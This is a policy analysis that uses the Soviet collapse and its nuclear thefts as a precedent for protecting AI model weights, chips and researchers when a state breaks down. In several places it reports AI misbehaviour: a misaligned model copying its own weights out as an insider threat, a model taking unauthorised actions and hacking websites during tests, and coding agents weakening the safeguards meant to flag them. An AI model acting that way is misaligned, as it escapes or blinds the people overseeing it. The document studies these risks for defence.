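The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in the 1990s that Congress should end the programme. It said the work had achieved very little, and that projects such as housing for former Soviet officers did nothing important to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. More seriously, it charged that American aid eased the Russian military's budget problems, freeing money for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons.

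The first charge was fair for the early years, when very little of the money for government-to-government work on material security had been spent. Some supporters were just as impatient. Allison writes that the programme got stuck in bureaucracy on both sides. He says an official task force under Howard Baker and Lloyd Cutler warned at the end of the Clinton administration that the risk of failure was still unacceptable. It estimated that finishing the job would cost $30 billion. Four years later, according to Allison, the work was only half done, and 44,000 bombs' worth of material was still vulnerable to theft.

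In Harvard Magazine's *Russia's "Loose Nukes"* (2000), Allison was gloomier still. He and Nunn thought that, despite a decade of progress, Russia's economic collapse and loss of government control had made the danger of loose nuclear weapons greater than before. No wave of known thefts followed. Supporters of the programme could be too pessimistic, as Cheney had been in 1991.

The charge that American aid freed Russian money for the military depends on what Russia would have done without the aid. An American fence left Russia more money for tanks only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the fence itself. In the mid-1990s it more often would have left the old fence broken, since many institutes could not even pay salaries, so the American money bought extra security and freed nothing. Money that an American laboratory spent on its own staff in Tennessee may have been wasteful, but it did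 not help Russia pay for a war in Chechnya.

Cato's argument became stronger as Russia grew richer. Russia took over the cost of dismantling its missiles in 2013, and in 2015 an American official said Russia would also pay for the security work that the Energy Department had planned. By then, at least some American aid was probably replacing money that Russia could have spent itself.

Whether the programmes were worth their cost depends on how much they lowered the chance of a nuclear explosion, which nobody can measure. Allison puts the total at $20 billion over twenty years. At an illustrative cost of $1 trillion for a nuclear explosion in a large city, the programmes would have paid for themselves if they lowered the chance of one such explosion by 2 percentage points. Someone could reasonably doubt that they did if Russian guards and a lack of buyers had already made the danger tiny,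 while those who think the army might easily have fallen apart would consider 2 points a modest requirement but would also have to show that American money helped prevent that collapse.

### A weakened state

All of this happened in a country that still had a government. Russia inherited the Soviet General Staff, the weapons ministry and much of the security service. Its police arrested thieves, its courts tried them, and its officials could sign contracts with American laboratories or refuse entry to their staff. The Nunn–Lugar programmes depended on these institutions, because they could buy a lock for a plant but needed Russian managers and guards to install it and keep it locked.

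The Soviet case is therefore good evidence of what happens to dangerous assets when a state becomes poor and loses some of its authority, but much weaker evidence of what happens when authority disappears altogether. The only close example of that is Sukhumi, where the uranium is still missing.

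## 2023 to 2026: applying the precedent to model weights

A loss like the one at Sukhumi could happen with artificial intelligence if a government lost control of the place where a company keeps an advanced model's weights.

### The argument in four steps

The argument from the Soviet precedent runs as follows:

1. Oversight of advanced AI depends partly on work that only a state does, such as prosecuting thieves and catching foreign spies.
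2. A state breakdown weakens that work, because the state can no longer pay the people who do it or make anyone obey them.
3. Weights, chips or skilled staff then pass to holders whom nobody supervises as closely.
4. Dangerous or misaligned systems become harder to find, correct or shut down.

Several authors defend the first step. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examine how well the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, employees of an AI company are alarmed by the system they are building but don't know which official to contact. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by specialists, regular interviews with employees, and inspectors stationed inside companies, as at nuclear plants. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting weights, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) think private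 background checks are inherently limited and that companies may need government help to withstand foreign intelligence services.

The third and fourth steps also have defenders. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that chips and weights could reach terrorists, that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and that nobody can reverse a public release. Wasil and colleagues warn that a leak could seriously undermine a government's ability to respond. Both groups write about theft, smuggling and deliberate release, but neither discusses the collapse of the state that was supposed to prevent them.

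The second step rests on the Soviet record. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the Soviet collapse in a single passage. They credit the Nunn–Lugar programme with helping to contain the danger, and conclude that the United States should urge China to safeguard its AI chips. This advice is for two working governments and concerns hardware. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) suggests the early Cold War as the closest historical parallel. No published work seems to build the whole argument on the Soviet collapse, so applying that precedent to AI is an inference from what happened to warheads, uranium and scientists.

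The Soviet collapse also offers two different precedents. The warheads had coded locks and an army that held together, while the uranium depended on police, fear and steady pay, and some of it was stolen. Which precedent applies to model weights depends largely on how they are protected.

### Who holds the weights

The Soviet state owned its bomb plants, employed everyone in them and ran the police who watched them. By contrast, private companies, mainly American, hold the weights of the strongest AI models. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. They cite an estimate that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025.

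A company with its own income can keep paying guards and engineers after the government stops paying its staff. This removes one cause of the Soviet thefts, but perhaps not the most important one. Smirnov complained about rising prices, not missing wages. A currency collapse would hurt an AI company's employees in the same way unless the company could raise their pay quickly or pay them in foreign currency.

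Private ownership also means that a government may not know what there is to guard. In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company planned to use the model only internally. The government may have heard about it earlier through private channels, but the public learned of it only when the company announced it.

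### What the state adds

A company can buy its own locks, guards and encryption, and governments can add counterintelligence, criminal law, vetting, export rules and inspection. Nobody has seen these protections fail at an AI company, so the Soviet record is the best available guide to which would fail first.

Counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies, matters most against the strongest attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that security agencies know a good deal about foreign hackers that they seldom share with private firms, and want them to share more. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed national security specialists, many of whom said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. If a government stopped paying its analysts, the warnings would stop first, and a company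 that had rarely received any might not notice.

Criminal law deters employees who could steal weights but would not risk prison. In a breakdown, the law would stay on the books, but enforcement would fail. Unpaid police with more urgent crimes might ignore a complaint about a copied file, and a thief in a breakaway region might be out of reach of any court. Russia gave Smirnov only probation even though its courts were working.

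Vetting means checking people before they get access and again while they have it. Thiergart and colleagues sort employees into five tiers, with the strictest checks for those who have custody of the weights. Employees would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company would rescreen them every 13 to 18 months, depending on their tier. But a company can check only the records the law lets it see, while a government has its own police and intelligence files. If officials stopped updating those files, people could fall into debt or change their loyalties while their clearances still looked valid. Even with rescreening every 13 months, such changes could go unnoticed for a year.

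Export rules bar companies from sending certain goods or know-how to certain buyers. Enforcement depends on officials who visit buyers and check shipments, so it would weaken as soon as the money for salaries and travel ran short. Weaker enforcement matters more for chips, which someone must carry across a border, than for weights. An export rule on weights would mainly restrain companies that already meant to obey the law.

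Inspection depends above all on authority. An inspector can do little if a company knows that nobody will punish it for refusing entry. Russia's nuclear regulator had this problem with Minatom in the 1990s.

Government testers have already produced useful findings about AI. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its cyber safeguards, so the incident does not show how it behaves for ordinary customers. A government that could not pay its testers would lose this source of warning.

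### Five security levels

How much a company would suffer from losing state protection depends on which attackers it can stop by itself. RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale of security levels for judging this. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways someone might gain access to a model's weights. They then estimated which of these attacks each of five classes of attacker could carry out. Each security level adds the protection needed against one class to the protection from the levels below.

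| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations and insiders | Central storage, software that makes copying harder, several people to approve sensitive access |
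| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, two vetted people always present |

The measures for level 5 come from the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, who assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

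RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2, but its scale does not include measures designed to stop them until level 3. Most of the Soviet thieves whose identities are known were insiders, so a company that had reached only level 2 would be poorly prepared for the kind of person who stole uranium.

The scale also rests on the assumption that the home country is fairly stable. In its analysis of state attackers, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to copy the weights in secret. It warns that a company will find it much harder to protect them if its own country's intelligence services are willing to act against it. RAND's list of 38 attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, but a company's security team could do little against an army. If the state broke down, part of the government might try to seize a data centre, much as Ukraine's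 defence ministry took over the administration of the missile troops in Ukraine. A security level that the company had earned in peacetime could then overstate how well the weights were protected.

### What developers disclose

In *Security*, a talk about data centres and weights, a lead author of the level 5 draft said that which level AI companies meet was "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered only her own estimate. Level 5 is still a goal. The task force behind the draft wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company adopt it within six months of deciding to.

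Anthropic has published some detail, but on its own scale. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company adopted its ASL-3 standard, which includes measures against the theft of weights, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard had excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and under a state's control, but that month Anthropic narrowed it to exclude insiders who were either. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so it is not equivalent to ASL-3.

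Anthropic changed its policy again in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company's security must now protect against insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry meet RAND's level 4 and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. This recommendation does not mean that Anthropic has reached level 4 itself.

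An incident in 2026 suggests why insiders are hard to exclude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at outside firms obtained a digital key and did unassigned work with Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the contractors' route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic found out through an outside tip, much as the Czech police had learned about the uranium in Prague.

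Hendrycks and colleagues don't think companies should aim for level 5, because they consider protection against a superpower implausible. They say it could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They would settle for stopping well-resourced terrorists and insiders with ideological motives, which is close to RAND's level 3. The Soviet thefts partly support this choice, because the known thieves were mostly ordinary employees and sailors. However, a foreign intelligence service would probably see a collapsing state as an opportunity, and a company at level 3 would have to face that threat without its government's help.

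The model itself might also act as an insider. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI that copies its own weights to an outside computer as a distinct insider threat. Many of the defences against spies would also work against it, but their draft has no measures specific to this case.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 argues that the company would detect such an escape and limit the damage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) was not convinced. He pointed to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Although this doesn't show that a model has copied its own weights, it does show that a company with money and staff, in a country with a working government, can take a long time to notice what its models are doing.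 During a state breakdown, fewer people outside the company would be looking for an escaped copy.

### How long a copy takes

A large model takes up a lot of storage. If it has a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, and the developer stores each in one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 billion bits a second would copy it in:

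8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds

This is about 2.2 hours. Smirnov needed three and a half months to take a small fraction of the uranium for one bomb.

A developer can use the size of the file as a defence. Thiergart and colleagues propose hardware that caps how much data can leave the protected area that stores the weights. They give no figure, because the right cap depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. At an illustrative cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the same terabyte would take 100 days to leave. A model a tenth of the size would take ten days, so smaller models need tighter caps.

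But the model's useful output has to fit under the same cap. At roughly six bytes per English word, 10 gigabytes a day is about 1.7 billion words. Split among 100 million users, that is 17 words each, far too few for a popular chatbot. It might be enough for a model that a company keeps for its own research, which is the use Thiergart and colleagues mainly had in mind. RAND also notes that commercial models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them.

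Of all the protections for weights, a hardware cap comes closest to the coded lock on a Soviet warhead. It would keep working even if the government fell or nobody was monitoring the network. But it only delays theft, and a delay of one hundred days is slightly shorter than the period in which Smirnov stole uranium without his employer noticing. Somebody still has to check the traffic before the time runs out. The cap also does not cover storage devices that people carry by hand. The draft standard allows large transfers on encrypted devices, so the company again depends on guards and a two-person rule.

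### Why an inventory finds nothing

Nuclear accounting would not detect a copied model, because the original stays in place. Under the formula that could have exposed Smirnov, a company that opens the month with one terabyte of weights, records no receipts or shipments and closes with one terabyte calculates:

1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

An honest inventory would have revealed the theft at Luch, but even a perfect inventory of model weights would show nothing missing if a thief had made fifty copies and left the original in place.

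A company therefore has to track access and traffic instead of stock. RAND's level 2 includes logs of all sensitive interactions with the weights and controls on copies within the company's network. Level 3 reduces the number of people with access, and level 4 uses hardware to protect the logs. Without that protection, a thief might be able to edit the log, much as Smirnov kept the records of the uranium he was stealing.

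Weights are still easier to guard than expertise, because an engineer can remember a model's basic design but nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. RAND explains in a later report that a company can gather its weights in one secure place, while research insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

Stolen model weights are also harder to recover than stolen uranium, because police who seize one copy cannot tell how many others exist. Once the Czech police had seized the uranium in Prague, nobody else could use it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both companies were based in stable countries, so weights can leak without a state breakdown. A breakdown could make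 such leaks more common, but two cases are too few to estimate by how much.

Someone who leaks model weights may also have a different motive from the Soviet thieves. Smirnov wanted money, so he needed a buyer. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some people in AI companies may want to release weights because they believe everyone should have access to the technology. They would not need a buyer, so the shortage of buyers that probably limited the harm from nuclear thefts would not stop them. A thief who wanted to run a large model privately would still need suitable chips, but someone who published the weights could leave others to find the chips.

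### Weights that anyone can download

Custody matters only for weights that someone is trying to keep secret. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and the best of these models are some months behind the best closed ones. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. A state breakdown would not change who can get an open-weight model, although it might leave fewer police to pursue people who misuse one.

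The existence of these models also limits how long a theft matters. If the gap were a constant six months, someone who stole the best closed model in January would have an advantage until about July, when anyone could download something as good. Stolen plutonium stays useful to a bomb-maker far longer. A thief could still do serious harm in six months, and the advantage would last longer if the stolen model was one its developer had never released.

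Stolen weights would also stay valuable for longer if governments restricted the release of dangerous models. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist, because such a model could help people engineer pathogens. If the agreement held, free models would stop catching up in that field, so developers would have to guard their weights for years. The agreement would also depend on every country where such models existed, since a breakdown in any one of them could put a copy online.

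## 2024 to 2026: chips and data centres as the countable part of AI

Anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it, and chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. This makes compute the part of AI that most resembles fissile material. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can control it more easily than data, algorithms or trained models:

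- Training an advanced model often takes thousands of chips in one large data centre, which uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.
- The owner of a chip can physically keep other people from using it.
- Inspectors can count chips and measure how much computing they do.
- Very few firms make them. Some steps in production depend on a single company, while every dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

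### Enrichment and training

Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model with enriching uranium. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both can have peaceful or harmful uses. Governments already track uranium with serial numbers, inspections and export controls, and the paper suggests they could track chips in similar ways.

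The comparison is inexact, as the paper acknowledges. Training does not change chips the way enrichment changes uranium. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The file of weights is the finished product, equivalent to the powder on Smirnov's balcony. Stolen chips produce nothing without data, electricity and skilled staff. But someone who downloads published weights can skip training entirely, while someone who downloads a bomb design still needs uranium.

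Chips are also harder for border guards to detect than plutonium, which a radiation portal monitor can pick up inside a suitcase. Chips are not radioactive, and a server full of restricted chips looks like any other server.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, counts chips in "H100-equivalents", named after the chip from the American company Nvidia that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s, much as nuclear accountants care about the uranium-235 in a container as well as its weight. Epoch AI's other figures suggest that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

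These are outsiders' estimates. For a single type of chip, the high end of the range is typically about twice the low end, which is slightly wider than the range of estimates for Soviet HEU, 700 to 1,200 tonnes. Nvidia knows what it has sold, but often sells to companies that build servers and sell them on.

Chips also lose their importance much faster than uranium does. They last for several years, though people in the industry disagree about how many, and the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, a hoard's share of it would fall from 3 percent to about 0.5 percent in two years. A government that lost track of chips for ten years would therefore have much less to worry about than one that lost track of plutonium for as long.

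### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale, even though the American government has had money, police and courts throughout.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power there. The researchers reached this figure from two directions:

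- To measure supply, they added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for allegations that might be false and then increased it for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- To measure demand, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave about 700,000.

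The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. For the first method, the researchers assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. They based this partly on detection rates of about a quarter for tax evasion and a third for corporate fraud. The second method came largely from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, but called the data on sellers' stock incomplete and probably unreliable.

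| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates confirm one another less strongly than they appear to in the table. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

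Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, but customs officers in two countries can also record legitimate trade differently. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 individual shipments, together worth $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. That total is tiny compared with the gap, but the group could count only shipments whose paperwork named the chips.

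Chip smugglers can find buyers much more easily than the uranium thieves could. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that America restricts, so dealers can advertise them openly with photographs. Even if a lack of buyers limited nuclear theft in the 1990s, that gives little reason to expect the same limit on chip smuggling.

### Two large cases and a Senate hearing

Almost 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, for allegedly sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million of them to China, and other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half of the chips got there.

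The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. News reports said it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its data centres. The formula for missing nuclear material works here too:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

The gap does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them to China.

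On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were getting the company's chips into China, which he had long denied. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he blamed a complicated supply chain in which other companies assemble computers from Nvidia's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he also said Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its sites. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

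Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that the Justice Department is also investigating. Outsiders who are refused access cannot tell theft from secrecy, as with the Russian buildings that American teams could not enter. Huang's admission of smuggling is still significant, because Nvidia had commercial reasons to keep denying it.

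### Checking where a chip is

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exported chips traceable. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to check whether each exported chip had gone somewhere illegal. The checks could include inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and "pings".

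In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China. The holder can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without faking the chip's identity.

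The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is the only source for this, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

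Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill for requiring only "periodic" inspections, because a holder who knows the date can move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

Lawmakers hoped to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman and the last person whose approval they needed, agreed on the day of Huang's hearing. Congress had not yet passed the package.

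Even if a ping system becomes law, it would give poor information during a state breakdown. A chip that stops responding may be in a smuggler's lorry or in its usual rack in a city without electricity. The system also needs people to keep the servers running, read the results and send an investigator.

### A data centre in a failing state

If the government of a country with a large foreign-owned data centre breaks down, several parties may have a claim to the site. The local government controls the roads and police, one company owns the chips, and another company may be using them. Epoch AI, for example, lists Colossus 1, a large American data centre, as owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI but used by Anthropic. Local guards may control access to the building while engineers on another continent control the software.

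Those engineers would have an advantage at first, because while the site was still online they could delete the weights stored there, cancel passwords and shut the machines down. An armed group that took the building an hour later might find the computers already wiped.

Electricity would be the next problem. Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Each H100 uses up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a site of that size would need about 140 megawatts. Diesel generators burn roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so running the site without the grid would take about 900,000 litres a day, or 26 road tankers. A group that could not protect a fuel convoy could not keep the site fully running for long.

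Repairs would also be difficult. At an illustrative failure rate of 5 percent a year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 14 a day. It would still have 95,000 working chips after a year, but a large training run spreads one calculation over many thousands of chips, and a single failure can halt it until staff restart it from the last saved point. A broken cooling pump or network switch could idle a whole room, and the spare part might have to come from abroad.

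These problems matter much less to a group that only wants to run a finished model. The one-terabyte model described earlier would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would need about 22 kilowatts, which a towable generator could supply on less than 200 litres of diesel a day. This setup could handle questions from a few people planning an attack, though it could not serve millions of customers. The group would not need the owner's weights, because it could load an open-weight model onto the blank computers.

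In 1992 officers in Moscow had the unlock codes for Ukraine's missiles. A group that seized a data centre today would probably find no such codes on the chips, so it would be in a stronger technical position than Ukraine was. Sastry and colleagues list ways to disable chips remotely, or to require several parties' approval for a risky training run, but they describe many of their proposals as sketches. A licence that the chips had to renew every month would give nearly the same control as Moscow's codes, since stolen chips would stop working within weeks. But if the state that issued the licences broke down, chips in stable countries might stop too.

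Ukraine had more to bargain with than the holder of a data centre would, because its warheads still alarmed Washington and Moscow years later. A data centre's equipment would be obsolete after four and a half years.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

No government or armed group is known to have seized a major AI data centre, but Iran has damaged several ordinary ones. In early March 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS said that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Six months later the Bahrain sites were effectively offline, and AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only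 in one of its three Emirati zones.

In July, Iran also claimed it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). But in a September statement, AWS traced the disruption to March.

The strikes suggest that a foreign government could stop a hostile group from using a data centre the group had seized, though doing so would wreck the building. But most AWS customers were soon working again from backups in other regions, and a group that had copied a model's weights elsewhere could likewise resume running the model there.

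The amount of computing power at risk outside the United States may grow. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China. But the United Arab Emirates plans a 5-gigawatt complex, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the complex would hold the equivalent of about 4.5 million, or a fifth of the world's total at the end of 2025. It may never reach that size, since OpenAI, its intended first tenant, had not signed a lease as of September 2026.

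### What a count of chips leaves out

With a complete inventory, analysts could tell how many chips were missing and calculate an upper bound on what their holder could train. Nuclear analysts make a similar calculation when they estimate "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. Epoch AI estimates that Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents, so they could train the model in about 81 days if somebody connected them all in one place. A group with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 900 days.

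However, better training methods keep reducing the number of chips that a given level of ability requires, whereas the IAEA has used 25 kg of HEU as its planning figure for decades. A chip count that was reassuring in 2026 might therefore no longer be so in 2028.

Inspectors also can't tell from an inventory which models the chips are running. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking the story. If it is true, an inspector who counted the chips before and after the visit would have found none missing.

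Customers can also use chips in other countries over the internet. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Scott's complaint that Chinese developers were accessing advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand this way. American rules generally allow such remote access, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling figures.

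Inspectors would have to examine a data centre's computations to learn what it is doing. Sastry and colleagues think governments would probably find such monitoring unacceptably intrusive with current methods, and they warn that even counting chips on site could expose secrets. After a breakdown, inspectors who found every chip in its rack could rule out theft of the hardware, but they would still depend on whoever held the site to tell them whether the chips were running a hospital's records system or a stolen model.

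## 2025 and 2026: AI researchers as carriers of expertise

A group that seized a data centre could run an open-weight model with little help, but it would need skilled people to train a better one. In the early 1990s, Western governments feared that Soviet weapons designers would sell their skills abroad. If a state that oversees advanced AI broke down, its AI researchers might scatter too, though probably for different reasons.

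### What a researcher could take

Much AI research is public, so only some of what a researcher knows is worth guarding:

- **Secret training methods.** Companies keep many details of their data and training to themselves. A researcher can carry some of these out by memory, because the useful part may be a single fact, such as which expensive experiment failed.
- **Engineering skill at scale.** Keeping one calculation running across thousands of chips takes people who have seen it break before. Like the skill of shaping plutonium, much of this is tacit, and it is spread across a team.
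- **Knowledge of security and safety systems.** A few employees know who can reach the weights, how much outgoing traffic sets off an alarm, and what kinds of AI misbehaviour the monitoring misses.

A training secret helps a rival catch up, but it loses value as other companies discover it too. Knowledge of a company's security could help a thief the same day. Safety staff could also do harm just by leaving. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If the people who understood those safeguards had left the country, perhaps nobody would notice the next such change.

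### Where the researchers are

The United States has more AI researchers than any other country, and many of them grew up elsewhere. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers with papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading conference. At the time, 59 percent worked at American institutions, 11 percent at Chinese ones and 10 percent in Europe. Of those working in the United States, 31 percent had earned their first degree there and 27 percent in China.

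In the sample, 100 people had come from China and were working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese institutions and 3 were in other countries. Of those 87 people, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

The ten who went to China mattered more than one would expect of so small a group. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars and makes the Kimi models, which many American start-ups now use. But Yang returned to a country with investors, engineers and chips. A researcher who fled to a place without them could do much less with the same knowledge.

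The Hoover Institution traced the 356 people who wrote the seven main papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found past employers or universities for 271 of them. Just over half, 145, had spent their whole careers in China, which is evidence that China can train leading researchers at home. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70 percent ended up in China. That share is high largely because the study sampled people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, and they usually live in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's figures are a better guide to whether researchers leave America.

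The number of AI researchers moving to America has fallen 89 percent since 2017 and 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These figures imply that for every 100 who arrived in 2017, about 55 arrived in the year before last and 11 in the latest, so about half of the fall came in a single year. Fortune (2026) notes that more researchers still enter the country than leave it. India had the largest net outflow of AI talent of any country in the Stanford data for 2025, more than twice Canada's, according to ThePrint.

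### China's travel limits

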